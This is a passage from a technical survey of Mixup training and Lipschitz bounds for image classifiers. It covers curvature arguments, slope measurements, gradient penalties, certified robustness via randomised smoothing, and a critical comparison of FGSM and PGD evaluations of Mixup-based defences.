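The case for Dynamic Feature Aggregation also includes the claim that ordinary Mixup reaches the Lipschitz ideal only if the mixed predictions equal the mixed labels. The evidence given that they differ is that networks reach only about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That figure is for test images, but the condition concerns training images, which networks usually fit much better. Also, a continuous network that matched every mixed label would match the labels of the two original images, so it would satisfy the condition automatically.

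The comparison of mixed predictions with mixed labels does lead to a correct result. Let $\tilde y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)y'$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\begin{aligned}\big\lVert f(\tilde x)-[\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')]\big\rVert\ \le\ &\lVert f(\tilde x)-\tilde y\rVert\\&+\lambda\lVert f(x)-y\rVert+(1-\lambda)\lVert f(x')-y'\rVert.\end{aligned}$$

The linearity gap is therefore at most the error on the mixed label plus the weighted errors at the two ends. Suppose that a network gives a cat picture a "cat" probability of 0.95, a dog picture 0.10, and their blend with $\lambda=0.7$ a probability of 0.66. For this probability the bound is

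$$0.04+0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.10=0.105.$$

The mixed prediction is $0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.10=0.695$, so the actual gap is 0.035. It is smaller than the bound because the errors partly cancel.

The Mixup loss limits the first of these errors. With two classes, Pinsker's inequality implies that if the cross-entropy on a blend exceeds its lowest possible value by $q$, the predicted probability is within $\sqrt{q/2}$ of the target. An average excess of 0.02 therefore means an average error of at most 0.1. If the network also fits the unmixed examples, its average linearity gap is small. This supports the original claim that Mixup encourages linear behaviour between training examples, at least where label conflict doesn't prevent a good fit.

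The curvature inequality's premise becomes useful here. Suppose that something other than Mixup limits $\kappa$, and that a class score stays within $e$ of the mixed label along an entire segment. Let $g(s)$ be the error at distance $s$ along it. The mixed label changes linearly, so $g$ has the same curvature as the score. Over a step of length $h$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$h\,\lvert g'(s)\rvert\ \le\ \lvert g(s+h)-g(s)\rvert+\frac{\kappa h^2}{2}\ \le\ 2e+\frac{\kappa h^2}{2}.$$

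Dividing by $h$ and choosing $h=2\sqrt{e/\kappa}$ shows that $\lvert g'\rvert\le2\sqrt{e\kappa}$, provided the segment is at least $2h$ long, so that there is room for a step in one direction or the other. The slope along the segment is then at most

$$\frac{\lvert y-y'\rvert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}+2\sqrt{e\kappa}.$$

For $t+0.01\sin(1000t)$, the bound gives $1+2\sqrt{0.01\times10{,}000}=21$, while the steepest slope is about 11. A close fit to Mixup's targets thus limits the slope when the curvature is already bounded. The bound applies only along the segments, and it requires the function to have a Lipschitz gradient, which a ReLU network with kinks lacks.

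### Averaging inside the model

A different way to remove oscillations is to build the averaging into the classifier. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel-convoluted Deep Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, replace a function $f$ by its average over a neighbourhood of each input:

$$f^K(x)=\int f(x-u)\,K(u)\,du.$$

The kernel $K$ sets the weight of each displacement $u$. In the experiments, it is a Gaussian with standard deviation $h$ in every coordinate. Mixup's targets lie along segments, while this averaging covers every direction around an input. Combining the two methods extends the averaging to the region around the segments.

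The average strongly damps oscillations much shorter than $h$. With $h=0.01$, it multiplies the term $0.01\sin(1000t)$ by $e^{-50}$, so it removes almost all of an oscillation that Mixup hardly penalises. But averaging with a symmetric kernel doesn't change a linear function, so the score $1000x$ and the term $A\,u\cdot x$ from the earlier construction keep their full slopes.

Bounded outputs do yield a Lipschitz bound. If $f$ takes values between 0 and 1, the slope of its exact Gaussian average is at most

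$$\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx\frac{0.4}{h}$$

everywhere in the input space, even if $f$ itself jumps. For $h=0.01$ this is 40, far above what an exact fit of the CIFAR-10 labels requires. A wider kernel gives a stronger bound but blurs the classifier more.

Kim and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging over one or five random displacements, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. With a single displacement, training amounts to adding Gaussian noise to the blended examples.

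Their theorems address the error on new data and assume from the start that $f$ is Lipschitz. The bound on the excess error contains one term proportional to $h$ and, with Mixup, another proportional to the smaller of the two mixing weights. To keep these terms from dominating as the number of examples $n$ grows, both quantities must shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. For 50,000 images, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.0045, while the smaller weight averages 0.25 at $\alpha=1$. The theorem therefore favours much weaker mixing than the experiments used.

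Kim and colleagues tested the combination on a ResNet-34. Adding the averaging to Mixup raised test accuracy from 96.11% to 96.39% on CIFAR-10, and from 78.47% to 79.12% on CIFAR-100, with the best of several settings in each case. Under a ten-step FGSM attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 51.8% to 56.1%. If the network draws fresh noise whenever the attack computes a gradient, some of that gain could be gradient masking.

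## Slopes measured in trained networks and slopes bounded by design

The arguments for a Lipschitz bound don't show how steep networks trained with Mixup are, and few people have measured it. The original Mixup paper found that Mixup reduced the gradients between training images, but nobody appears to have published an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network trained with it. Other methods control the slope directly, and some guarantee an upper limit.

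### Bounds from below and above

The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a network is the matrix of its partial derivatives at $x$, with one row per output and one column per input. Its spectral norm $\lVert J(x)\rVert$ is the steepest slope at $x$ in any direction, and the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest such slope over all inputs. For layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_m$ and ReLU units in between,

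$$\max_{x\in S}\lVert J(x)\rVert\ \le\ L\ \le\ \lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert\cdots\lVert W_m\rVert,$$

where $S$ is any set of sampled inputs. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector.

The lower bound accounts for every direction at each sampled point. For the earlier function $u+1000v$, the slope along a Mixup segment is 1, while the full gradient has length about 1000 everywhere on that segment. But sampling can miss a steep region between the sampled points.

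The upper bound covers all inputs, but it is calculated as if each layer's steepest direction fed into the next layer's steepest direction. Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product of the norms is 100, although together the layers leave every vector unchanged. These errors multiply across layers, so overestimating by a factor of 6.3 at each of 50 layers gives a total overestimate of about $10^{40}$ times.

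A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function, and its exact Lipschitz constant is the slope of its steepest piece. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 512 units allow up to $2^{512}$ combinations, or about $10^{154}$. A well-designed search can rule out many of them, but Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in general.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant during ordinary training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training, and the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no finite upper bound unless the magnitude of the inputs is limited, because their attention layers multiply functions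 of the input together.

They argue that the lower bound is the better guide to slopes near real data. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, the largest slope at the training points was 136. A dense search with a million points found 144, while the product of the layer norms was 389. The steepest slopes lay near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. A dense search is impossible for images, because a grid with only two values for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs would have about $10^{925}$ points.

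For ImageNet they instead took the 1,000 images at which a ResNet-18 was steepest and blended them in a million random combinations. The typical slope at these blends was less than twice that at the original images. This suggests that, at least in that network, slopes at blends aren't vastly steeper than at the original images, though there could still be steep regions elsewhere.

Even the lower bound takes almost as much computation on all of ImageNet as training the network once, because it requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh therefore used subsets for their largest experiments.

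Their results also show that comparing the slopes of networks trained by different methods could easily mislead. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of width 256, trained on a small collection of one-dimensional signals, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the slope increased with width until the networks were just wide enough to fit the training data, then decreased. A network trained with Mixup may therefore have a smaller slope only because it had fitted its training examples less closely when the slope was measured.

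### Measurements of networks trained with Mixup

Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and procedure, one with Mixup and one without. They evaluated both on the same blends of randomly chosen training images, and counted a prediction as a miss if it matched neither blended image's class. The Mixup network had fewer misses and smaller gradient norms. The paper plots both results as curves but doesn't state the values in its text.

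The miss rate doesn't measure steepness. A network that jumps from "cat" to "dog" halfway between two images has no misses, although its slope is infinite at the jump. Mixup also trains the network on points between images, so fewer misses there are unsurprising.

The gradient norms are more relevant because they include directions away from the segments. But they are averages over blends, and Khromov and Singh warn that the average Jacobian norm can be much smaller than even their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the average alone can't support a claim about that constant.

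It is also unclear from the caption whether the gradients are of the logits, the probabilities or the loss. The choice changes the result considerably in the two-point logistic regression example, which has inputs $-1$ and 1. The table compares the Mixup solution, $w=3.5$, with the steeper score $20x$.

| Slope measure | Mixup solution, $w=3.5$ | Steeper score, $w=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score, everywhere | 3.5 | 20 |
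| Average slope of the probability between the points | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Largest slope of the probability | 0.88 | 5 |
| Distance from each point to the decision boundary | 1 | 1 |

The average probability slope hardly differs, because both functions rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over the same distance. The slopes of the scores differ almost sixfold, yet both classifiers make the same decisions. A smaller gradient norm between training images can therefore occur even if the decision boundary hasn't moved. Also measuring the margin would help distinguish a change of scale from a real change in the classifier.

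Carratino and colleagues report the size of their penalty terms for trained networks, but no Jacobian norms.

They also propose a correction at test time, which can change the network's confidence without changing its Lipschitz constant. Because Mixup trains on inputs shrunk towards the mean $\bar x$, they shrink each test input in the same way and expand the output again:

$$\text{prediction}(x)=\bar y\Big(1-\frac1{\bar\theta}\Big)+\frac1{\bar\theta}\,f\big(\bar\theta x+(1-\bar\theta)\bar x\big).$$

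When we differentiate, the factor $\bar\theta$ from the input cancels the $1/\bar\theta$ outside. The corrected function therefore has the same slope at $x$ as $f$ has at the shrunken input, so its steepest slope over all inputs is the same as that of $f$.

Experiments with wrong labels give one reason to expect smaller slopes from Mixup. Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of CIFAR-10's training labels and found that the lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant rose while the network could still memorise the wrong labels, then fell when it no longer could. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Their standard network ended with a training error of 0.28% on the replaced labels, so it had memorised nearly all of them. With Mixup at $\alpha=8$, the error on those labels was 86%. If memorising wrong labels requires steep slopes, Mixup should produce smaller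 slopes on such data. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and it wouldn't imply a bound for a network trained on clean labels.

A recent measure examines the same segments as Mixup. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, record a network's output along the line between two inputs and fit it with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials $T_k$, a standard family in which $T_k$ has degree $k$:

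$$f(tx+(1-t)x')\approx\sum_{k=0}^{K}c_k\,T_k(2t-1),\qquad \text{effective degree}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}k\,\lvert c_k\rvert.$$

Effective degree gives more weight to high-degree terms because they describe bends and oscillations. A straight line from 0 to 1 has an effective degree of 0.5, while a step from 0 to 1 in the middle has one of about 1.9 if we cut off its exact expansion at degree 5. The measure can therefore detect a jump that an average slope would miss.

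However, a low effective degree doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant. The function $u+1000v$ also has an effective degree of 0.5 along a segment in the $u$ direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues also define a normalised version, which divides by $\sum_k\lvert c_k\rvert$ and equals 0.5 for both $t$ and $1000t$.

In their comparison of training methods, a small vision transformer reached 87.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training, 87.81% with a direct penalty on the Jacobian, 88.83% with Mixup, and 90.82% with a penalty on the effective degree. The Mixup result had a standard deviation of 1.48 points over three runs, so its advantage over the first two methods is uncertain. Penalising slopes through the Jacobian barely changed accuracy in this experiment, even at the best of several strengths, so a gain in accuracy from Mixup wouldn't be evidence that Mixup had reduced slopes.

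### Penalising the slope directly

Mixup and gradient penalties can use the same kind of input while asking for different things. WGAN-GP, a training method for generative adversarial networks, draws random points $\hat x$ on lines between real and generated images and adds

$$\mathbb E\big(\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert_2-1\big)^2$$

to the discriminator's loss. The function $u+1000v$ can have a Mixup loss of zero under squared error, but its gradient penalty is nearly a million. The penalty covers every direction at $\hat x$, whereas Mixup specifies only the output there.

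The penalty still doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. It is an average over sampled points, so it may miss a narrow, steep region between them, and training may not reduce it to zero. It also penalises slopes below 1, which fits WGAN-GP's theory but isn't needed for a robust classifier. Computing it requires differentiating a gradient, so each training step takes more computation.

Gyawali and colleagues added a penalty to Mixup on the steepest change near each training input. Unlike WGAN-GP's penalty, theirs is always lower for a smaller slope. They approximate the steepest direction with one extra backward pass through the network.

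The table gives mean error rates for MixMatch with and without the penalty, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Data | Labelled images | MixMatch, error (%) | With slope penalty, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 12.90 ± 2.10 | 9.47 ± 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 8.73 ± 0.29 | 7.59 ± 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 6.29 ± 0.11 | 5.44 ± 0.06 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 3.26 ± 0.13 | 3.09 ± 0.13 |
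| SVHN | 4,000 | 2.87 ± 0.05 | 2.81 ± 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 31.67 ± 0.30 | 29.11 ± 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15,000 | 28.50 ± 0.11 | 26.21 ± 0.15 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels are clear. The largest gain, on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, depends partly on the baseline. MixMatch's published error there was 11.08%, but Gyawali and colleagues got 12.90% when they ran it in their own code. The improvement is 3.4 percentage points over their own run and 1.6 over the published figure. Gyawali and colleagues also calculated these benchmark errors on the unlabelled images that the networks had used during training, so the figures don't measure performance on new images.

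The gain from adding a slope penalty is some evidence that ordinary Mixup hadn't already made the slope as small as was useful, but the experiment doesn't isolate the slope as the cause. The penalty discourages predictions from changing under a deliberately chosen perturbation, much like virtual adversarial training, an older method for learning from unlabelled images. It might help by making the guessed labels more consistent. Gyawali and colleagues didn't test their penalty without Mixup.

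One of their checks also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on slopes, though it relies on a single run and can't settle the matter. Searching for the steepest direction with two steps instead of one should make the penalty more accurate, but in that run, with 250 labels, classification accuracy was 88.4%, compared with an average of 90.5% with one step.

### Building the limit into the layers

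Limiting each layer so that the product of the layers' norms is at most 1 bounds the network's slope at every input. The bound holds even when the product overestimates the slope, though the limit then restricts the network more than necessary.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, or spectral norm, which is estimated during training by a few steps of repeated multiplication. The estimate can be slightly too low, so a strict certificate requires a reliable upper bound on the norm of the finished layers. The method also scales every direction in a layer by the same factor. If each layer stretches a signal half as much as it stretches its steepest direction, ten normalised layers shrink that signal to about a thousandth of its original size.

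Parseval networks address this loss by keeping the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular to one another and close to length 1. This keeps all the singular values close to 1, so fewer signals fade. Training enforces the condition only approximately, so any certificate must still use the matrices' actual norms. Moustapha Cissé, a co-author of the original Mixup paper, had proposed Parseval networks with other colleagues earlier in 2017.

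Later designs make the condition exact. One way is to train a matrix $A$ with $A^\top=-A$ and use

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$$

as the weight matrix. For any vector $v$, the product $v^\top Av$ is zero, so $(I-A)v$ and $(I+A)v$ both have squared length $\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert Av\rVert^2$. Multiplying by $W$ therefore never changes a vector's length. The price is a matrix inversion, or an equivalent calculation, whenever the weights change.

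ReLU units can still discard signal, because they replace negative values with zero. Sorting pairs of values instead also has Lipschitz constant 1 but keeps both values. Sorting lets such a network represent $\lvert x\rvert$ exactly. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(\lvert x\rvert,-\lvert x\rvert)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. The Lipschitz ideal for the earlier three-point example has this V shape.

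With a global bound, the margin certificate gives each correctly classified input a guaranteed radius. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least $r$. It can understate robustness because the certificate may be loose.

Mixup could reduce the certified radius of a network whose slope is bounded by design, without moving the decision boundary. For example, suppose two training points of opposite classes lie at $-7$ and 7, and the score is $wx$ with $w$ capped at 1. Standard training pushes $w$ up to the cap, so the score at each point has magnitude 7 and the certified radius is 7, the full distance to the boundary. Mixup with $\alpha=1$ leads to a score of magnitude about 3.5 at each point, so $w$ is about 0.5. The boundary is still 7 away, but a certificate based on the designed limit of 1 guarantees a radius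 of only about 3.5.

Dividing the score by 2 inside the training loss would restore the full radius, because Mixup would then give $w=1$. When the points are less than 7 apart, the cap keeps Mixup from reaching the score that minimizes its loss, so both methods give $w=1$ without rescaling. Mixup is therefore compatible with a Lipschitz design, but the scale of the logits in the loss needs to be chosen carefully. This small example does not test whether blended images would help a deep network of this kind classify new images.

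### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for a network whose own slope is unknown. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value in every copy, runs the network on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to a single run of the network.

Suppose that the network returns class $k$ for a share $p>1/2$ of all noisy copies of $x$. An attacker now moves $x$ by $\delta$. For a given $p$, the share falls fastest if the network's boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to $\delta$. Even in that case the new share is

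$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Class $k$ keeps its majority as long as this is above 1/2, so the guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius is

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. The kernel-convoluted networks of Kim, Kim and colleagues use the same averaging, but their general slope bound of about $0.4/\sigma$ would guarantee a radius of only 0.50 at a share of 0.9. The formula above gives a larger radius because it uses the share at the particular input.

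Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on a statistical lower bound. If the network assigns 100,000 noisy copies of an image to the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993. The largest radius this test can certify is therefore about $3.8\sigma$, and the test requires running the network 100,000 times per image. A larger $\sigma$ raises that limit but makes the noisy images harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 28, much larger than the radii it certifies.

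The guarantee holds however the network was trained, but training determines $p$. Ordinary Mixup blends an image with another training image and does not specifically address noise around the image. SmoothMix, which Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead blends an image with an adversarial version of itself, found by attacking the smoothed classifier. As the share of the adversarial version grows, the target moves from the smoothed classifier's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes, a predicted "cat" probability of 0.9 and an adversarial share of 0.3, the target for "cat" is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$.

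SmoothMix lowers confidence along a direction in which the smoothed classifier is vulnerable, whereas Mixup's directions depend on which two images happen to be paired. SmoothMix needs much more computation than Mixup because it computes an attack for each training image, averaged over noisy copies. The blending itself adds no guarantee, since the certified radius still comes from the noise and the measured share $p$.

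## Robustness to adversarial examples

The main theoretical argument that Mixup protects against adversarial examples is a theorem by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, which compares the Mixup loss with the loss under a small attack. In experiments on trained networks, Mixup helped a great deal against FGSM attacks but hardly at all against PGD attacks.

### A bound on the loss under attack

Take logistic regression with score $f(x)=w\cdot x$, $d$ input values and labels 0 and 1. An attacker who may move an input by an $\ell_2$ distance of $\eta$ does best to move it straight against its correct class, which shifts the score by $\eta\lVert w\rVert$. To second order, the loss on example $i$ is then

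$$\tilde\ell_i(\eta)=\ell_i+\eta\,\lvert p_i-y_i\rvert\,\lVert w\rVert+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The theorem has two stated conditions. The model must classify every training example correctly, and every input must have length at least $c_x\sqrt d$ for some constant $c_x>0$. Let $R$ be the smallest value of $\lvert\cos(w,x_i)\rvert$ over the training inputs, and let $\tilde L_{\text{mix}}$ be the second-order approximation of the Mixup loss from the expansion around each training example. Then

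$$\tilde L_{\text{mix}}\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_i\tilde\ell_i(\varepsilon\sqrt d),\qquad \varepsilon=R\,c_x\,\mathbb E[1-\lambda].$$

The expectation uses the reweighted distribution of $\lambda$ from that expansion, so $\mathbb E[1-\lambda]=\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$.

The proof compares the two approximations term by term. If the inputs have mean zero, a correctly classified example contributes $\mathbb E[1-\lambda]\,\lvert p_i-y_i\rvert\,\lvert w\cdot x_i\rvert$ to the first-order part of the Mixup loss. Since $\lvert w\cdot x_i\rvert$ is at least $\lVert w\rVert\,R\,c_x\sqrt d$, this contribution is at least the first-order term of the attack. The same holds for the second-order terms because the average of $(1-\lambda)^2$ is at least the square of the average of $1-\lambda$. The theorem requires correct classification because a misclassified example would contribute a negative first-order term.

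With assumed values of $R=0.05$, $c_x=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, the radius is

$$\varepsilon=0.05\times0.5\times\tfrac13\approx0.008,$$

or about $2/255$ per pixel value, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At $\alpha=0.2$ it falls to $0.9/255$. The assumed $c_x$ is generous, too. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c_x$ depends on the shortest input in the training set, not a typical one.

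Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with ReLU units or max-pooling that satisfy $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$ and have zero second derivatives at the training points. For these networks, $R$ is the smallest $\lvert\cos(\nabla f(x_i),x_i)\rvert$. They measured $R$ on 100 random points in ten dimensions, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. It rose from 0.00002 before training to 0.06 afterwards, and the cosine exceeded 0.8 for several points. However, cosines tend to be much smaller in high dimensions. For two random directions, the typical size is about 0.3 in ten dimensions and 0.02 in CIFAR-10's 3,072.

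### What the bound leaves open

A low average loss still allows many errors. With two equally common classes and $\alpha=1$, the exact Mixup loss can't go below 0.25, and each misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log2\approx0.69$. Even if the inequality held for the exact losses, a network at this minimum could therefore misclassify up to 36% of its training examples under attack.

The theorem also doesn't compare Mixup with standard training. In the earlier example with points at $-1$ and 1, the theorem covers attacks of size $1/3$. At the Mixup solution, $w=3.5$, the exact loss under such an attack is about 0.09. Under standard training, $w$ grows without limit and the same loss goes to zero. In both cases, the decision boundary is at distance 1 from each point.

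For networks there is a further gap, because the approximate attack uses only the gradient at the original image. A ReLU network's gradient changes as the attacker crosses from one linear piece to the next, and PGD can exploit those changes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues accept this limit. They claim robustness against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave multi-step attacks to future work on combining Mixup with adversarial training.

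### How Mixup can move the boundary closer

Mixup can make a classifier easier to attack. Chidambaram and Ge showed in 2024 that linear models trained with mixed or smoothed labels rely only on the features that vary least, while standard training with weight decay can also use features that vary more. Relying only on the low-variance features makes a model less robust if they separate the classes by only a small distance.

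A four-point example shows the effect exactly. Class 1 has points at $(0.1,1)$ and $(0.1,3)$, class 0 has points at $(-0.1,-1)$ and $(-0.1,-3)$, and the classifier uses the linear score $w\cdot x$. The first feature is constant within each class but separates the classes by only 0.2, while the second varies within each class and separates them by at least 2.

Mixup's loss on these points is lowest when all class-1 points have the same score and all class-0 points have its negative. Only a classifier that ignores the second feature can produce these scores. With $\alpha=1$, the optimum is $w\approx(35,0)$, which gives scores of $\pm3.5$. Standard training converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is proportional to $(0.1,1)$.

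| | Direction of $w$ | Distance from the nearest point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | $(0.1,1)$ | 1.005 |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.1 |

Mixup has brought the boundary ten times closer. The theorem still holds here, but the $\ell_2$ radius $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is only about 0.01, because $R$ is small for the points with a large second feature. A bound on the adversarial loss can therefore be valid even when Mixup makes the classifier much less robust than standard training does. We can't tell from this example how often image data have this structure.

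### FGSM and PGD give opposite impressions

Early attack results looked very good for Mixup. In the 2018 Manifold Mixup paper, Verma and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with white-box FGSM. Accuracy was 36.3% with standard training, 56.1% with adversarial training against seven-step PGD, 71.5% with Mixup and 77.5% with Manifold Mixup, so Mixup seemed to beat adversarial training on this test. On SVHN, accuracy was 21.5% with standard training, 57.0% with Mixup and 65.9% with Manifold Mixup, but PGD training did better, at 72.8%.

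However, they found no significant improvement from Manifold Mixup against PGD. Four years later, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2022) measured how large the difference is in *Robust Representation via Dynamic Feature Aggregation*. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM, PGD with steps of $2/255$, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which looks for a small perturbation that changes the network's decision. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

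| Training | No attack | FGSM, $8/255$ | PGD, 8 steps, $4/255$ | PGD, 16 steps, $4/255$ | CW, $c=0.01$ | CW, $c=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 38.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixup | 97.0 | 60.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 30.3 | 2.4 |
| Manifold Mixup | 97.1 | 59.3 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 51.5 | 11.1 |
| Dynamic Feature Aggregation | 96.8 | 74.2 | 32.1 | 22.1 | 81.4 | 74.7 |
| Adversarial training | 92.2 | 49.0 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 87.1 | 67.2 |

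The Mixup network is 11 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained network under FGSM at $8/255$, but 65 points less accurate under 16-step PGD, even though PGD is limited to $4/255$. Any adversarial example within $4/255$ of an image is also within $8/255$, so the Mixup network's true robust accuracy at $8/255$ is at most 1.2%, and FGSM missed existing adversarial examples for at least 59% of the test images.

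The gain against FGSM also depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, Mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 11.7% to 27.3%, but under 16-step PGD, accuracy was 0.1% with Mixup and 0.4% with standard training. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM was 4.2% with Mixup and 4.3% with standard training.

A longer attack at the full budget gives a similar result. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with Mixup on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images with 200 steps of PGD at $8/255$. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 3.1%. A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class rather than any error, reduced accuracy to 1% or less. Its successes also count as untargeted errors, so the untargeted attack missed some adversarial examples even after 200 steps.

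### Why one step misses so much

Suppose that a network classifies a cat image and the images around it as "cat", except for a band between $3/255$ and $5/255$ away in the gradient's direction, which it classifies as "dog". FGSM takes a single step of $8/255$ and passes over this band. PGD with steps of $2/255$ lands inside it on the second step. FGSM can also fail because the best direction changes along the way.

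This is a mild form of gradient masking. The gradient at the image gives a single-step attack a poor direction, but PGD can still reach adversarial examples by following the gradients along its path. That agrees with a check in the Manifold Mixup paper, where a long search with no distance limit defeated the network. Such a check can detect a network whose gradients are useless everywhere, but it can't show that high accuracy under FGSM reflects real robustness.

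The network remains vulnerable partly because the training blends cover only some directions around each image. Verma and colleagues suggest that the blends still overlap with some possible adversarial examples and force the attacker to search more widely, which takes more computation. PGD searches more widely than FGSM.

Mixup also penalises slope only weakly in directions where the data vary little, and an adversarial perturbation can lie in such a direction. For example, photographs differ mostly in broad areas of light and colour, while a perturbation can be a fine pattern of pixel changes that hardly appears in the difference between two photographs.

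### Testing Dynamic Feature Aggregation

Dynamic Feature Aggregation has the most striking result in the table, keeping 22% accuracy under 16-step PGD without training on any adversarial examples, compared with 1.2% for Mixup. The proof of its Lipschitz bound fails, but the method could still work in practice, so the measurements are worth assessing separately from the proof.

Some of the gain against PGD seems to come from the feature loss. When Liu and colleagues combined ordinary Mixup with the method's fixed orthogonal classifier, accuracy under 16-step PGD was only 2.7%, so the classifier alone doesn't explain the 22%.

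The PGD attack hadn't converged. Going from 8 to 16 steps lowered the mixup network's accuracy from 32% to 22%, while the adversarially trained network lost only 0.4 points. More steps would probably have lowered the mixup network's accuracy further. Its 74% accuracy under FGSM at twice the perturbation budget is weak evidence of robustness, because FGSM missed adversarial examples for at least 52% of the test images.

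*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much reported accuracy can fall when the original attacks did not converge. It re-tested an ensemble of networks whose developers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.01.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ten-step attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
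| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack that starts from misclassified images | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

That case shows why a ten-point drop between 8 and 16 steps leaves the final value unknown, though it doesn't prove that Dynamic Feature Aggregation would also fall to zero.

The CW results have a different problem. In its standard form, this attack minimises

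$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,\max(m(x+\delta),0),$$

where $m$ is the margin of the correct class. An unchanged image has a value of $c\,m(x)$, so a perturbation that removes the margin lowers the objective only if its squared length is below $c\,m(x)$. With ordinary logits, a margin of 10 and $c=0.01$ would allow a length of 0.32. The orthogonal classifier's scores are cosines, which keeps the margin for ten classes to about 1, and the same $c$ then allows a length of only 0.1. For comparison, changing every CIFAR-10 value by $4/255$ gives a length of 0.87.

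The CW attack may look weaker only because the scores are smaller. The test of Mixup with the orthogonal classifier supports this explanation, since adding that classifier raised accuracy under CW with $c=0.01$ from 30% to 71% but raised accuracy under 16-step PGD by only 1.5 points. Tuning $c$ for each network would have made the comparison fairer.

Liu and colleagues summarise robustness by averaging accuracy over five attacks, which gives 56.9% for their method, Dynamic Feature Aggregation, and 19.6% for Mixup. This average overstates robustness because an attacker can choose the attack that works best on each image. Against such an attacker, Dynamic Feature Aggregation would have at most 22% accuracy, its result under the PGD attack. Their adversarially trained network had 66% accuracy under the same attack. The corresponding figures were 7% and 36% on CIFAR-100, and 5% and 20% on Tiny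 ImageNet. Their tests included neither AutoAttack nor any attack that works without gradients.

### Mixup inside adversarial training

Models trained adversarially resist PGD much better than models trained with Mixup, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so several groups have tried to combine the two methods. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) average two Mixup losses for every batch, one on blends of the original images and one on blends of their adversarial versions. Both losses use the original labels, mixed as usual.

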